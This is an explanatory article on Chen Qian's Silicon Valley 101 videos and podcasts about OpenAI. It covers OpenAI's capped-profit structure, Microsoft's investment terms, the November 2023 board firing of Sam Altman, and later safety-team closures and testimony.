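# Chen Qian's Silicon Valley 101 videos on OpenAI's history and corporate structure

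## The channel, its presenter and its programmes on OpenAI

Silicon Valley 101 (硅谷101), which uses the English name Valley101, is a Chinese-language media outlet based in Silicon Valley that makes a podcast and a video series about technology and business. Chen Qian (陈茜), a co-founder and former television reporter, presents the videos. In 2023 the outlet published two videos on OpenAI, the American organisation behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The April video covers OpenAI's growth and the rival investors around it. The November video covers OpenAI's unusual structure and the conflict on its board. It came out within a week of the board firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, who had returned to the job by then.

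### OpenAI, nonprofits and AGI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025). A nonprofit has a charitable purpose and no owners to whom it may pay profits. It can charge for its work, pay good salaries and own companies, but it must put whatever it earns back into its purpose. Its board has no shareholders to answer to. Most universities and hospital systems in the United States are nonprofits, and nonprofits make up roughly 4 percent of the country's economy. The form is awkward for a laboratory that needs to buy enormous amounts of computing power, because a nonprofit can't raise money by selling stakes in itself.

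To get around this, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit in 2019, which limited investors' returns to a set multiple of their investment. This structure was in place when both videos came out. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced it by turning the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI had announced beforehand that the nonprofit would stay in charge and become a large shareholder.

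OpenAI said it started as a nonprofit because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its stated mission is that AGI should benefit everyone. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* opens with a September 2022 exchange in which the podcaster Guy Raz asked Altman why the organisation had begun as a nonprofit. Altman replied that AGI "really does deserve to belong to the world as a whole". He called himself "very pro-capitalism" but said AGI was "sort of an exception".

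The term AGI has never been precisely defined. In *OpenAI Part2*, a podcast episode on the organisation's early years, Huet (2024) broadly treats it as a machine that can think and solve problems like a human mind. By September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the AGI era had in some sense already begun. He expected the previous model, the new one (Astra) or the next to cross most people's threshold for AGI, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) reported in *OpenAI总裁* ("OpenAI's president") for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

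### The outlet and Chen Qian

The podcast's first episode went out on 10 February 2020. 硅谷101's *Episode Archive* held 224 episodes by mid-December 2025, and the count has since reached 247. On its own site, 硅谷101 describes the podcast as a technology show that shares the newest technology, knowledge and ideas. The show also covers business more generally, and it takes up OpenAI when the company is in the news. In the last two months of 2023, it released episodes on OpenAI, the business of Formula One, weight-loss drugs and American court rulings about cryptocurrency.

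The videos are on YouTube, and the outlet's work also appears on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. In podcast episode E107, the hosts recommend a collection of AI tutorials on Bilibili that includes the outlet's video on GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT.

Chen is a former CNBC reporter with a master's degree in data journalism from Stanford University, according to CES's *Qian Chen*, a speaker biography from the Las Vegas technology fair, where she was on the programme for a session about investing in AI. The Org's *Qian Chen*, an entry in a directory of company staff, lists her as co-founder and chief operating officer of Valley101. It also lists an earlier bilingual job at CNBC Asia, where she hosted a financial segment, reporting posts at Phoenix TV and Wall Street Multimedia, and a first degree from Syracuse University. The Org describes her as reporting and moderating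 for CNBC "since 2019", including sessions in Davos, while CES calls her a former reporter there. Neither biography is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each page was last updated.

### The programmes on OpenAI

The outlet began covering OpenAI more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, with a July 2020 podcast episode on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. In a note to the episode, the outlet predicted that the technology would have a deep influence over the next five to ten years, perhaps longer. The table lists the programmes on OpenAI's history, structure and leadership, and includes that episode for context.

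| Date | Title | Format | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2020 | 人工智能又一里程碑式突破,GPT-3红了 ("Another AI milestone: GPT-3 is a hit") | Podcast, episode 23, 56 minutes | None |
| Undated; before November 2023 | E107, "AI Explosion: Very Early History of OpenAI" (start of the English title, which goes on to AI-made images) | Podcast, 45 minutes | "Jin Fang", guest |
| 26 April 2023 | OpenAI成长史：顶级资本的冲突与科技大佬们的理想主义 ("How OpenAI grew up: the clash of top capital and the idealism of the tech magnates") | Video | None |
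| 22 November 2023 | E131, OpenAI动荡始末:两股硅谷势力的角逐与"执剑人"Ilya ("The OpenAI upheaval from start to finish: a contest of two Silicon Valley forces, and Ilya the 'Swordholder'") | Podcast, 61 minutes | Zhou Hengxing (周恒星), Chen Qian (陈茜), Tao Fangbo (陶芳波) |
| 23 November 2023 | 聊聊OpenAI奇葩的架构以及董事会冲突 ("On OpenAI's bizarre structure and its board conflict") | Video | None |
| 17 December 2023 | E134, OpenAI治理架构,以及非营利组织对抗微软的三大经典战役 ("OpenAI's governance structure, and three classic battles of nonprofits against Microsoft") | Podcast, 62 minutes | Zhou Zainan (周载南), Zhang Lu (张璐) |
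| 4 June 2024 | E153, 聊聊被过度营销反噬的Sam Altman与OpenAI的深层危机 ("On Sam Altman, bitten by too much marketing, and OpenAI's deeper crisis") | Podcast, 75 minutes | None |

None of these programmes has been available in full, as a recording or as a transcript. The two videos are known only by title, date and YouTube identifier (mEnhPDCttBs for April, RMHavWOK6Ag for November), and the podcast episodes by their titles, tags and a few lines of description. A title can show what a programme is about but not what the presenter argued. For example, the November title describes OpenAI's structure as 奇葩, which literally means an exotic flower and in everyday Chinese is a half-mocking word for anything weird, but it is unknown whether Chen went on to defend the structure or blame it for the crisis.

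It is also uncertain who made each episode. Chen's name is among the tags of E131, the episode on the upheaval of November 2023, but not those of E134 or E153. The tags are a rough guide at best, because they include both the speakers and the people they discuss. E131's tags also name Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist who had sat on the board that fired Altman. Chen is clearly tagged as a participant, though the tags don't give her role. Her absence from the tags of the later two episodes is weaker evidence, since those of E153, which runs for 75 minutes, don't name any of its speakers. It is safer to credit E134 and E153 to the outlet alone.

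E131 is the closest thing to a companion piece for the November video. It came out one day earlier and, according to its description, looks at OpenAI's long-standing tensions through Sutskever, whom many regarded as the decisive figure in the affair. The "Swordholder" of the title is a figure from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, the one person entrusted with a deterrent that could destroy two civilisations. The podcast and video may draw on the same week's research, as would be natural for a small outlet, and Chen's presence on E131 makes this more likely, but no record confirms it. They also differ in emphasis, since E131's title centres on a person and the video's on a corporate structure.

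The guest on 硅谷101's podcast episode *E107|AI Explosion* had worked at OpenAI in its early days. The English summary gives the guest's name as Jin Fang, which may be a garbled spelling. According to the summary, the guest described how varied the founders' research interests were and talked about Universe, a project to build a general agent that could play any game a person controls with a mouse and keyboard. Universe is an example of the work OpenAI did while it was still purely a nonprofit and had no product to sell.

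E134 comes closest to taking a position on governance. Its description suggests Wikipedia's arrangements as a model for choosing directors and trustees more openly. It then discusses Wikipedia, the Linux Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation, which had all at some point gone up against Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time. Zhou Zainan, one of the two people named in the episode's tags, had appeared on the programme a month earlier in the episode on cryptocurrency regulation. There is no basis for attributing the Wikipedia suggestion to Chen's video from three weeks before E134.

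E153 followed in June 2024, after a run of bad news for OpenAI. Its description highlights the break-up of the "superalignment" team, which was responsible for keeping future AI systems in line with human goals, and the deletion of a rule against "military and warfare" uses. It also raises the questions of how to judge these upheavals and what larger trouble may lie behind them.

The release dates limit what each programme could cover. In April 2023 nobody outside OpenAI had reason to expect the board to fire Altman that autumn, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, had not yet sued. The November programmes came out a day or two after Altman returned, before OpenAI released the findings of the investigation into his firing in March 2024 and before the former director Helen Toner gave her account that May. Only E153 came out after both.

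Coverage of OpenAI's structure seems to decline after that, though the outlet's tags are too inconsistent to prove it. For example, E134 is about OpenAI but lacks the tag "sam altman", which only E131 and E153 carry. No episode title from late May to mid-December 2025, the period in which OpenAI completed its conversion, concerns the company's structure. 硅谷101 tagged three episodes "openai" in those months. The July episode tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and analysed its design, while those in October and November covered the building of data centres and who was paying for it. The archive covers only the podcast, so the coverage in the videos of those years may differ.

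### The videos in a university lecture

The two videos have one documented use in teaching. 胡琳 (Hu Lin) of Sichuan University included both in the references for an October 2024 lecture on the recent history of AI, part of the university library's programme. Both videos stayed on the list when Hu updated the slides for sessions on 10 March (Hu, 2025) and 24 September (Hu, 2025). The references credit them to the outlet and don't mention Chen. They give the dates Hu consulted the videos as 27 April and 24 November 2023, each the day after the video came out. The link to the April video starts at 214 seconds, so Hu seems to have copied the address partway through watching.

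The lecture starts with the 2012 auction of Geoffrey Hinton's three-person company in a casino hotel, then covers DeepMind and its Go-playing program AlphaGo, and ends with OpenAI. Its last part has a slide headed "peculiar company structure" (奇特的公司结构), followed by a timeline of the firing titled "palace intrigue, season one". These slides overlap with the subject of the November video but may not summarize what Chen presented.

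Hu's slides are not evidence of what Chen said in the videos, because they draw on several works and none credits a particular statement to either video. Hu's list had five entries in 2024 and seven by September 2025, including a Chinese edition of a book by the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz, a *Times* article Metz co-wrote, an episode of another Chinese podcast and *The OpenAI Files*, a critical dossier by two American watchdog groups. Some slides more likely come from these than from the videos. Metz's book opens with the casino auction, and the article opens with the quarrel between Musk and Google's Larry Page at Musk's 2015 birthday party, which Hu uses to introduce OpenAI. Other slides deal with events of 2024 and 2025, which neither video could have covered. The lectures are good evidence, though, that a university teacher found the videos worth using within a day of their release.

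## From nonprofit to capped profit, and Microsoft's money

The April 2023 video came out three months after Microsoft made its largest investment in OpenAI, so it could cover OpenAI's whole transition from a laboratory funded by donations to a company with one very large backer. How Chen explained each step is unknown, as is how the video used the contrast between capital and idealism in its title. OpenAI's documents and press reports describe the steps and OpenAI's stated reasons for them.

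### A laboratory that ran on donations

OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and backers including Musk, Altman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. In its founding statement, it promised to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also promised to open its patents and research to the public and to collaborate freely with other institutions, according to the timeline in 胡 (Hu)'s slides.

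OpenAI was legally a tax-exempt charity and a Delaware "non-stock" corporation, according to Chicago Booth Review. Someone who gave it $10 million in 2015 got no claim on anything it might invent.

The $1 billion was a promise, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the first few years. That suggests they were thinking of a research group whose main expense was its researchers.

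Universe, the game-playing project that the guest on podcast episode E107 described, dates from this period. Its agent was meant to use the same controls as a person, so researchers wouldn't have to build a special connection for each game. The idea was ambitious, but it was one of several at OpenAI, which hadn't yet settled on a single line of work.

The guest, "Jin Fang" in the English summary, may be Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia who was OpenAI's first intern. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Jim Fan on Nvidia's Embodied AI Lab*, Fan talks about spending the summer of 2016 at OpenAI on a project called World of Bits. Chartable's *Jim Fan on Nvidia's Embodied AI Lab*, a directory entry for the same interview, describes World of Bits as part of Universe. The name, the period and the project all fit. The summary of E107 calls the guest "her", which doesn't fit Fan,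 but if the name is wrong, the pronoun could be too.

### The cost of computing

In early 2017, research progress led OpenAI to realise that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk. By that summer, according to the same timeline, Musk and the other leaders had agreed that a for-profit company was the next step. They couldn't agree on who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

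OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that Musk once supported a for-profit, so the timeline isn't a neutral record. Its claim about computing is easier to believe, because later models did grow enormously. Hu's slides list GPT-1 in 2018 at 110 million parameters, GPT-2 in 2019 at 1.5 billion and GPT-3 in 2020 at 175 billion, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-1. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a model with more of them generally takes more computing to train. Even if donors had paid the full $1 billion, it would not have covered the "billions" OpenAI thought it needed.

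In 2018, according to Hu's slides, OpenAI offered the chipmaker Intel a 15 percent stake for $1 billion, which would have valued OpenAI at about $6.7 billion. It offered another 15 percent in exchange for server chips. Intel turned the offer down. OpenAI's willingness to take payment in chips supports its explanation that it needed money mainly for computing.

Since a nonprofit has no 15 percent to sell, a deal like this one depended on putting a company underneath it.

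### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019, OpenAI created that company, OpenAI LP. TechCrunch noted when it was announced that LP stands for "limited partnership", not "limited profit". In a limited partnership, one partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and stay out of management. The nonprofit's board ran OpenAI LP. Investors and employees were entitled to a share of its returns, which OpenAI could use to attract researchers as well as funding.

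OpenAI wrote several protections for its mission into the arrangement. Irpan (2020) noted in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that investors and employees had to sign agreements that put OpenAI's principles ahead of profit. According to OpenAI's announcement, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. When the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, only directors without a stake could vote. For example, directors with a stake would be barred from voting on whether to use a spare $500 million to pay investors or fund more research.

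The cap, a separate protection, limited the total an investor could ever receive, not the profit in any one year. For the first round of investors, which included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, OpenAI set the limit at 100 times their investment. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

An investor who put $10 million into that first round could receive at most 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. The table shows how the money would be split at different levels of success.

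| Total return on the $10 million stake | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

In the first three rows, the investor gets what an ordinary investor would get, and the cap makes a difference only in the last. Few investments come near a hundredfold return, which requires gains of about 58 percent a year for ten years, or about 26 percent a year for twenty. Shortly after the announcement, Irpan compared a hundredfold return to what people make by getting into an extremely successful company early.

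The main criticism at the time was that this limit was too high. TechCrunch reported that some people thought it might leave OpenAI no different from any other AI startup. OpenAI defended the figure as "commensurate with" the risks its first investors were taking, and said its goal was for most of the value it created to benefit everyone.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different futures. If OpenAI became a merely successful software company, the cap would bring the nonprofit nothing. If it built AGI and earned more than any company before it, most of the money could go to the nonprofit. The cap was designed for the second case. In the first, the mission depended on the board's control and the voting rules, which applied regardless of how much OpenAI earned.

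The second case later seemed less remote than it had in 2019. If an early investor had bought in when the whole company was worth $3 billion, and later fundraising hadn't diluted the stake, it would reach its cap on paper when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. OpenAI raised money at that valuation in March 2025. However, the cap applied to the money investors actually received, not to the value of their stakes.

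The 100-times cap applied only to the first round, though this is widely misunderstood. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as the risks fell. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a forum post written to correct the misunderstanding. At a multiple of nine, the same $10 million could return at most $90 million, so the nonprofit would start to benefit much sooner.

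OpenAI later loosened the limits. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the 100-times cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, it would double in about four years. A rising cap delays the point at which returns start going to the nonprofit instead of investors, and if the company grows more slowly than the cap, that point never comes.

### What Microsoft paid and what it received

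Microsoft made the large investment that Intel had declined to make. According to Hu's slides, it invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, a total of $13 billion. The slides describe the first investment as mostly credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and a little cash. OpenAI got the computing it needed, and Microsoft gained a demanding customer for its data centres. The first investment probably cost Microsoft less than $1 billion, since the price of cloud services normally includes a profit.

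The 2019 deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's "preferred partner" for turning anything short of AGI into commercial products, Fortune (2019) reported. Greg Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. Licensing was meant to pay for the work on AGI. Hu's slides overstate the 2019 terms, as he described them, by saying that Microsoft received exclusive use of OpenAI's technology.

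Third, Microsoft received a share of future profits. The 100-times cap didn't apply to its investment because it wasn't part of the first round. A hundredfold return on $13 billion would be $1.3 trillion, while a single-digit cap would keep the return below $130 billion.

Despite Microsoft's large investment, the nonprofit's board still controlled the company, and Microsoft had no seat on that board when the April video came out.

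People often said that Microsoft "owned 49 percent" of OpenAI. Hu's slides also show a 49 percent shareholding for its $13 billion. The figure seems to come from reports about the 2023 investment. In January 2023, the news site Semafor reported that Microsoft would take 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and would then have a 49 percent stake. Other investors would have another 49 percent, and the nonprofit 2 percent. On those terms, OpenAI would have to distribute about $17.3 billion in profits before Microsoft got its $13 billion back.

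In December 2023, as regulators were taking an interest in the partnership, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company owned no part of OpenAI and was only entitled to a share of the profits OpenAI distributed. This is more accurate than calling Microsoft an owner. A shareholder with 49 percent of an ordinary company would normally have 49 percent of the votes and could collect profits indefinitely, but Microsoft had no such votes and its claim on profits would end once it reached its cap. It became a shareholder in the ordinary sense only with the 2025 conversion, which gave it about 27 percent of the new company.

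It is unknown whether the April video described Microsoft as an owner or as an investor with a right to profits.

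## The 2023 board conflict and the question of who controls the lab

Microsoft's $13 billion investment gave it no votes, so in November 2023 only the nonprofit's six directors could decide whether Altman kept his job. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Asplund, in *OpenAI governance by force*, put OpenAI's value at $86 billion. The November video is about this mismatch between the size of the board and the value of what it governed, though Chen's explanation of it is unknown.

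### The board's power over the company

OpenAI's directors chose one another, and investors and employees had no vote. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. A majority of OpenAI's board could remove the chief executive or a fellow director. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, reproduced in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman被解雇* ("OpenAI CEO Sam Altman fired"), the board called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

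The directors' power also covered research. Under OpenAI's charter they could halt its work on AGI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, whose writer had asked Toner on stage less than two months earlier whether she would really do it. She demurred. (Since the 2025 conversion, a safety committee has been able to halt releases, and 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* credits it with "teeth".)

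Altman had used the board's power as a selling point. At a Bloomberg conference in the summer of 2023, an interviewer asked why people should trust him with so much power. "You shouldn't," he replied, according to Marketplace's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024). He added that the board could fire him, which he thought was important.

The argument for such a board is that someone should be able to stop a dangerous project without losing money. The argument against it is that nobody can correct the directors if they get it wrong. Directors with no shares may also misjudge how people with a lot of money at stake will react.

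Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements, so each seat mattered more. That autumn, Altman confronted Toner about a paper she had co-written. He thought it too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, and he reportedly tried to get her off the board, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had three of the five votes without her. But Toner stayed, and Sutskever sided with the three outside directors, giving them four of the six votes.

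### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, those four dismissed Altman. They removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay on as president, and they made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman quit the same day. By the next morning, people at Altman's house were designing a backup company called "Phoenix", according to the notes to Brockman's 2026 interview, *OpenAI Co-Founder*.

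Over the weekend, the board reportedly agreed in principle to take Altman back, but the talks broke down, according to Sherwood News' *Control Alt delete*. The directors then hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling on the board to reinstate the two men and resign. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

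OpenAI announced Altman's return late on 21 November. 蔡, 马 and 秦 (2023), in *OpenAI动荡背后的理想与现实* ("The ideals and reality behind the OpenAI upheaval"), counted four chief executives in five days, with Altman as both the first and the last. They attributed his return to mediation by Microsoft and pressure from the staff, neither of which had any formal say.

| Party | Vote on Altman's job | Leverage |
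|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit board | Yes | Legal authority over OpenAI |
| Microsoft | No | Computing, investment money it had yet to hand over, and jobs for anyone who left |
| Staff | No | Work that nobody else could quickly take over |
| Other investors | No | A planned purchase of employees' shares at the $86 billion valuation |

Microsoft had more leverage than its contract suggests. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft promised that January, much of it as cloud computing credit. The board could legally have refused to give in, but it would have been left controlling a well-known charity with very few researchers, while Microsoft, its cloud supplier, hired the rest.

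It is harder to say why almost everyone signed. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, a podcast interview, the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui argued that staff wanted Altman back because "they all have an interest in the for-profit". She said the employees who once worked for the nonprofit had moved to the company, so few people were left to stand up for the nonprofit. The planned share sale supports this, since many employees expected to make a great deal of money from it within weeks. But the board had also fired a popular leader and refused to explain why, which would have angered even staff with no shares, so the letter doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

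The directors did get some concessions in return. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

### Sutskever as Swordholder

硅谷101's podcast E131, in which Chen took part, told the story of the crisis through Sutskever. He was a natural choice because *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), published on 18 November, had already placed him at the centre of the upheaval.

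The nickname "Swordholder" (执剑人) adds an interpretation. In Liu Cixin's novels, the Swordholder deters alien invaders with a switch that would broadcast the location of their home planet. Other civilisations would then destroy that planet, and very likely Earth as well. The threat works only while the aliens believe the Swordholder would use it. Luo Ji, the first Swordholder, convinces them for decades. The public then chooses a gentler successor, Cheng Xin. The aliens attack within minutes of the handover, and she can't bring herself to press the switch.

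To a listener who knows the story, the nickname suggests someone who has power over everyone's fate but can't use it without wrecking what he is protecting. Sutskever was in a similar position, because the outside directors were one vote short of a majority without him, and his vote nearly emptied the company. He doesn't exactly match either character, since he cast his vote and then tried to reverse the decision three days later. The outlet could assume that most of its audience would recognize the reference. A Chinese television version of the first novel had come out that January, and in February 2024 硅谷101 released an episode with the series' visual director, Lu Beike (陆贝珂).

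E131's title also describes the affair as a contest between two Silicon Valley forces, but neither the title nor the show note identifies them. Other Chinese commentary from that week suggests which forces listeners probably had in mind. *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023), which first appeared on the question-and-answer site Zhihu on 19 November, describes a business faction under Altman and a research faction under Sutskever competing for OpenAI's limited supply of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Altman's side wanted them for ChatGPT and a planned store for customised chatbots, while Sutskever's side wanted them for GPT-5, agents and safety research. The shortage was real, and days before the firing OpenAI stopped accepting new paying ChatGPT subscribers because it couldn't keep up with demand.

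ViniWang called the conflict a struggle between two lines (路线之争), a phrase associated with factional disputes in Communist Party history. In this version, Altman's plan to share revenue with the makers of those chatbots worsened an old disagreement. Some of the evidence is weak because it comes from a Reddit screenshot in which an anonymous person claims inside knowledge.

American commentators reached a similar view from better evidence. The programmer Willison (2023) thought that reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic* "strongly supports the theory" of a deep disagreement over whether to commercialise rapidly or progress cautiously towards AGI. Others went further and supposed that Sutskever had seen something alarming. Musk wrote that something had "scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam", and "What did Ilya see?" became a popular catchphrase, according to Manning's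 book chapter of the same name.

胡 (Hu)'s timeline of the crisis starts in the same place, with a 14 November letter in which OpenAI researchers warned the board that a project called Q* might threaten humanity. Reuters reported the letter after Altman's return. The Verge then quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the board never received it.

### Safety, commerce and honesty

Some evidence against the "safety against commerce" reading predates E131. On 18 November, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices and came from a breakdown in communication. Shear wrote two days later that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Neither statement is conclusive, because Lightcap wanted Altman back and Shear had only just arrived.

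In March 2024, OpenAI released the findings of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. The investigators concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the firing, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Their findings carry some weight because they interviewed people and read documents that no journalist had seen, but they worked for the board that replaced the one that fired Altman, and OpenAI published only a summary.

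Altman said afterwards that he had believed a former director, presumably Toner, was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled it "with more grace and care". In a podcast interview that May, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that he was disappointed to see her revisit these matters, and pointed to the investigation.

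Sutskever had said almost nothing in public about his reasons until October 2025, when he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The testimony concerned a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the outside directors before the firing, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of turning them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The departures earlier in 2023 had changed the board in this way.

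Sutskever had mostly seen screenshots and complaints about management, much of the material from Murati, which doesn't fit the idea of a scientist who panicked after seeing a powerful new model. Limitless, a podcast about AI, overstates this as "a year of plotting with Mira Murati". Sutskever had been thinking about it for a year, but he described Murati mainly as a source of material. Her part had already come out in 2024, in a *New York Times* article that the essayist Gwern lists in a collection of links on OpenAI. The article reported that she had brought questions about Altman's management to the board. She replied that she had never approached the board, but had answered directors who came to her.

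Sutskever admitted that he had relied on second-hand accounts without checking some of them with the people involved, which is an important weakness in his testimony. He also thought the board had rushed the process and lacked experience.

In video testimony in the same case in May 2026, Murati said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Her evidence doesn't independently confirm Sutskever's memo, since she supplied much of the memo's material. But it is first-hand and given under oath, and it resembles Toner's complaint about safety processes.

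On this evidence, the directors acted in November 2023 largely for the reason they gave, which was that they didn't believe what Altman told them. Safety still mattered, because some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews, and a company in a hurry to release products has a motive to skip them. A part-time board can't inspect a laboratory itself, so its power to halt dangerous work is of little use if the chief executive misleads it. E131's contest of two forces may well describe how OpenAI's staff had divided, but it explains less well why four directors acted when they did.

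### How the programmes portray Altman

硅谷101's clearest judgement on Altman is the title of E153, from June 2024, which says his excessive marketing has backfired. The guest was Luo Yihang (骆轶航), founder and chief executive of the Chinese technology news outlet 硅星人, according to 硅谷101's *骆轶航*. The title is unusually harsh for the show, though it is unclear whether Luo or the hosts came up with it. The note to E131, by contrast, barely mentions Altman.

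The timing helps explain the change. Two weeks before the episode, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) linked OpenAI's latest troubles to the boardroom crisis six months earlier. In one of them, OpenAI's marketing backfired. When the company introduced a talking version of ChatGPT that May, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of a film in which Scarlett Johansson plays an AI companion. Johansson then revealed that she had turned down his request to voice the product, and said one of its voices sounded "eerily similar" to hers. Altman replied that the voice belonged to another actress and that OpenAI had never meant it to resemble Johansson's. He apologised for poor communication and withdrew the voice.

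The first controversy in E153's show note is the end of the superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power, according to 胡's slides. Fortune later reported that the team never received close to that much. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) treated the episode as proof of its title. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then published a longer defence, which The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called "ultimately vague". OpenAI moved the team's work into its general safety research.

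That is a reasonable way to organise research if the people and computing power move with it. But OpenAI has since done much the same with two other teams. In early 2026 it broke up its seven-person mission alignment team, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. That August it dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). E153's hosts were asking about a single closure, and the later ones give more reason to ask their question.

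The other controversy in the note is OpenAI's removal of the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. OpenAI said it wanted simpler rules that were easier to apply. It said it still prohibited using its tools to harm people or develop weapons, but that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The change allowed OpenAI to take on military customers, but it did not give general permission for warfare. In June 2025, the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

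### Wikipedia as a model for choosing a board

In podcast E134, 硅谷101 pointed to Wikipedia's way of choosing directors. A better selection method might help if OpenAI's board failed partly because its six members answered to nobody. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has up to 16 trustees. Volunteer editors and affiliated groups select candidates for eight seats, the board appoints seven trustees for their expertise, and the last seat belongs to Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales. Only editors who have contributed enough can vote.

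Wikimedia had its own boardroom crisis in December 2015, when its board expelled James Heilman, a trustee whom the editors had elected. The chief executive, Lila Tretikov, resigned two months later after a revolt by staff and volunteers, and in 2017 the editors voted Heilman back in. Although elections didn't prevent the conflict, they gave outsiders a way to correct the board without threatening to destroy the organisation, and OpenAI had no comparable mechanism.

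It is less clear who would vote at OpenAI. Wikipedia's editors make the product, and most have no financial stake in it. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its staff, but about 95 percent of them sided with Altman, and they had a financial interest in the outcome. A board they elected would probably never have fired him. ChatGPT has enough users to form an electorate, but they have no shared record of work that could be used to decide who is eligible.

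The larger difference is money. Volunteers can write an encyclopedia in their spare time, but OpenAI needs data centres, which can't be built that way. The Wikimedia Foundation takes in roughly $180 million a year, mostly in small donations. By late 2023 OpenAI had raised about $13.3 billion, by Asplund's count, which would take Wikimedia more than 70 years to collect. That was very unusual even for a startup. Uber had raised about $1.5 billion before it reached $1 billion in revenue.

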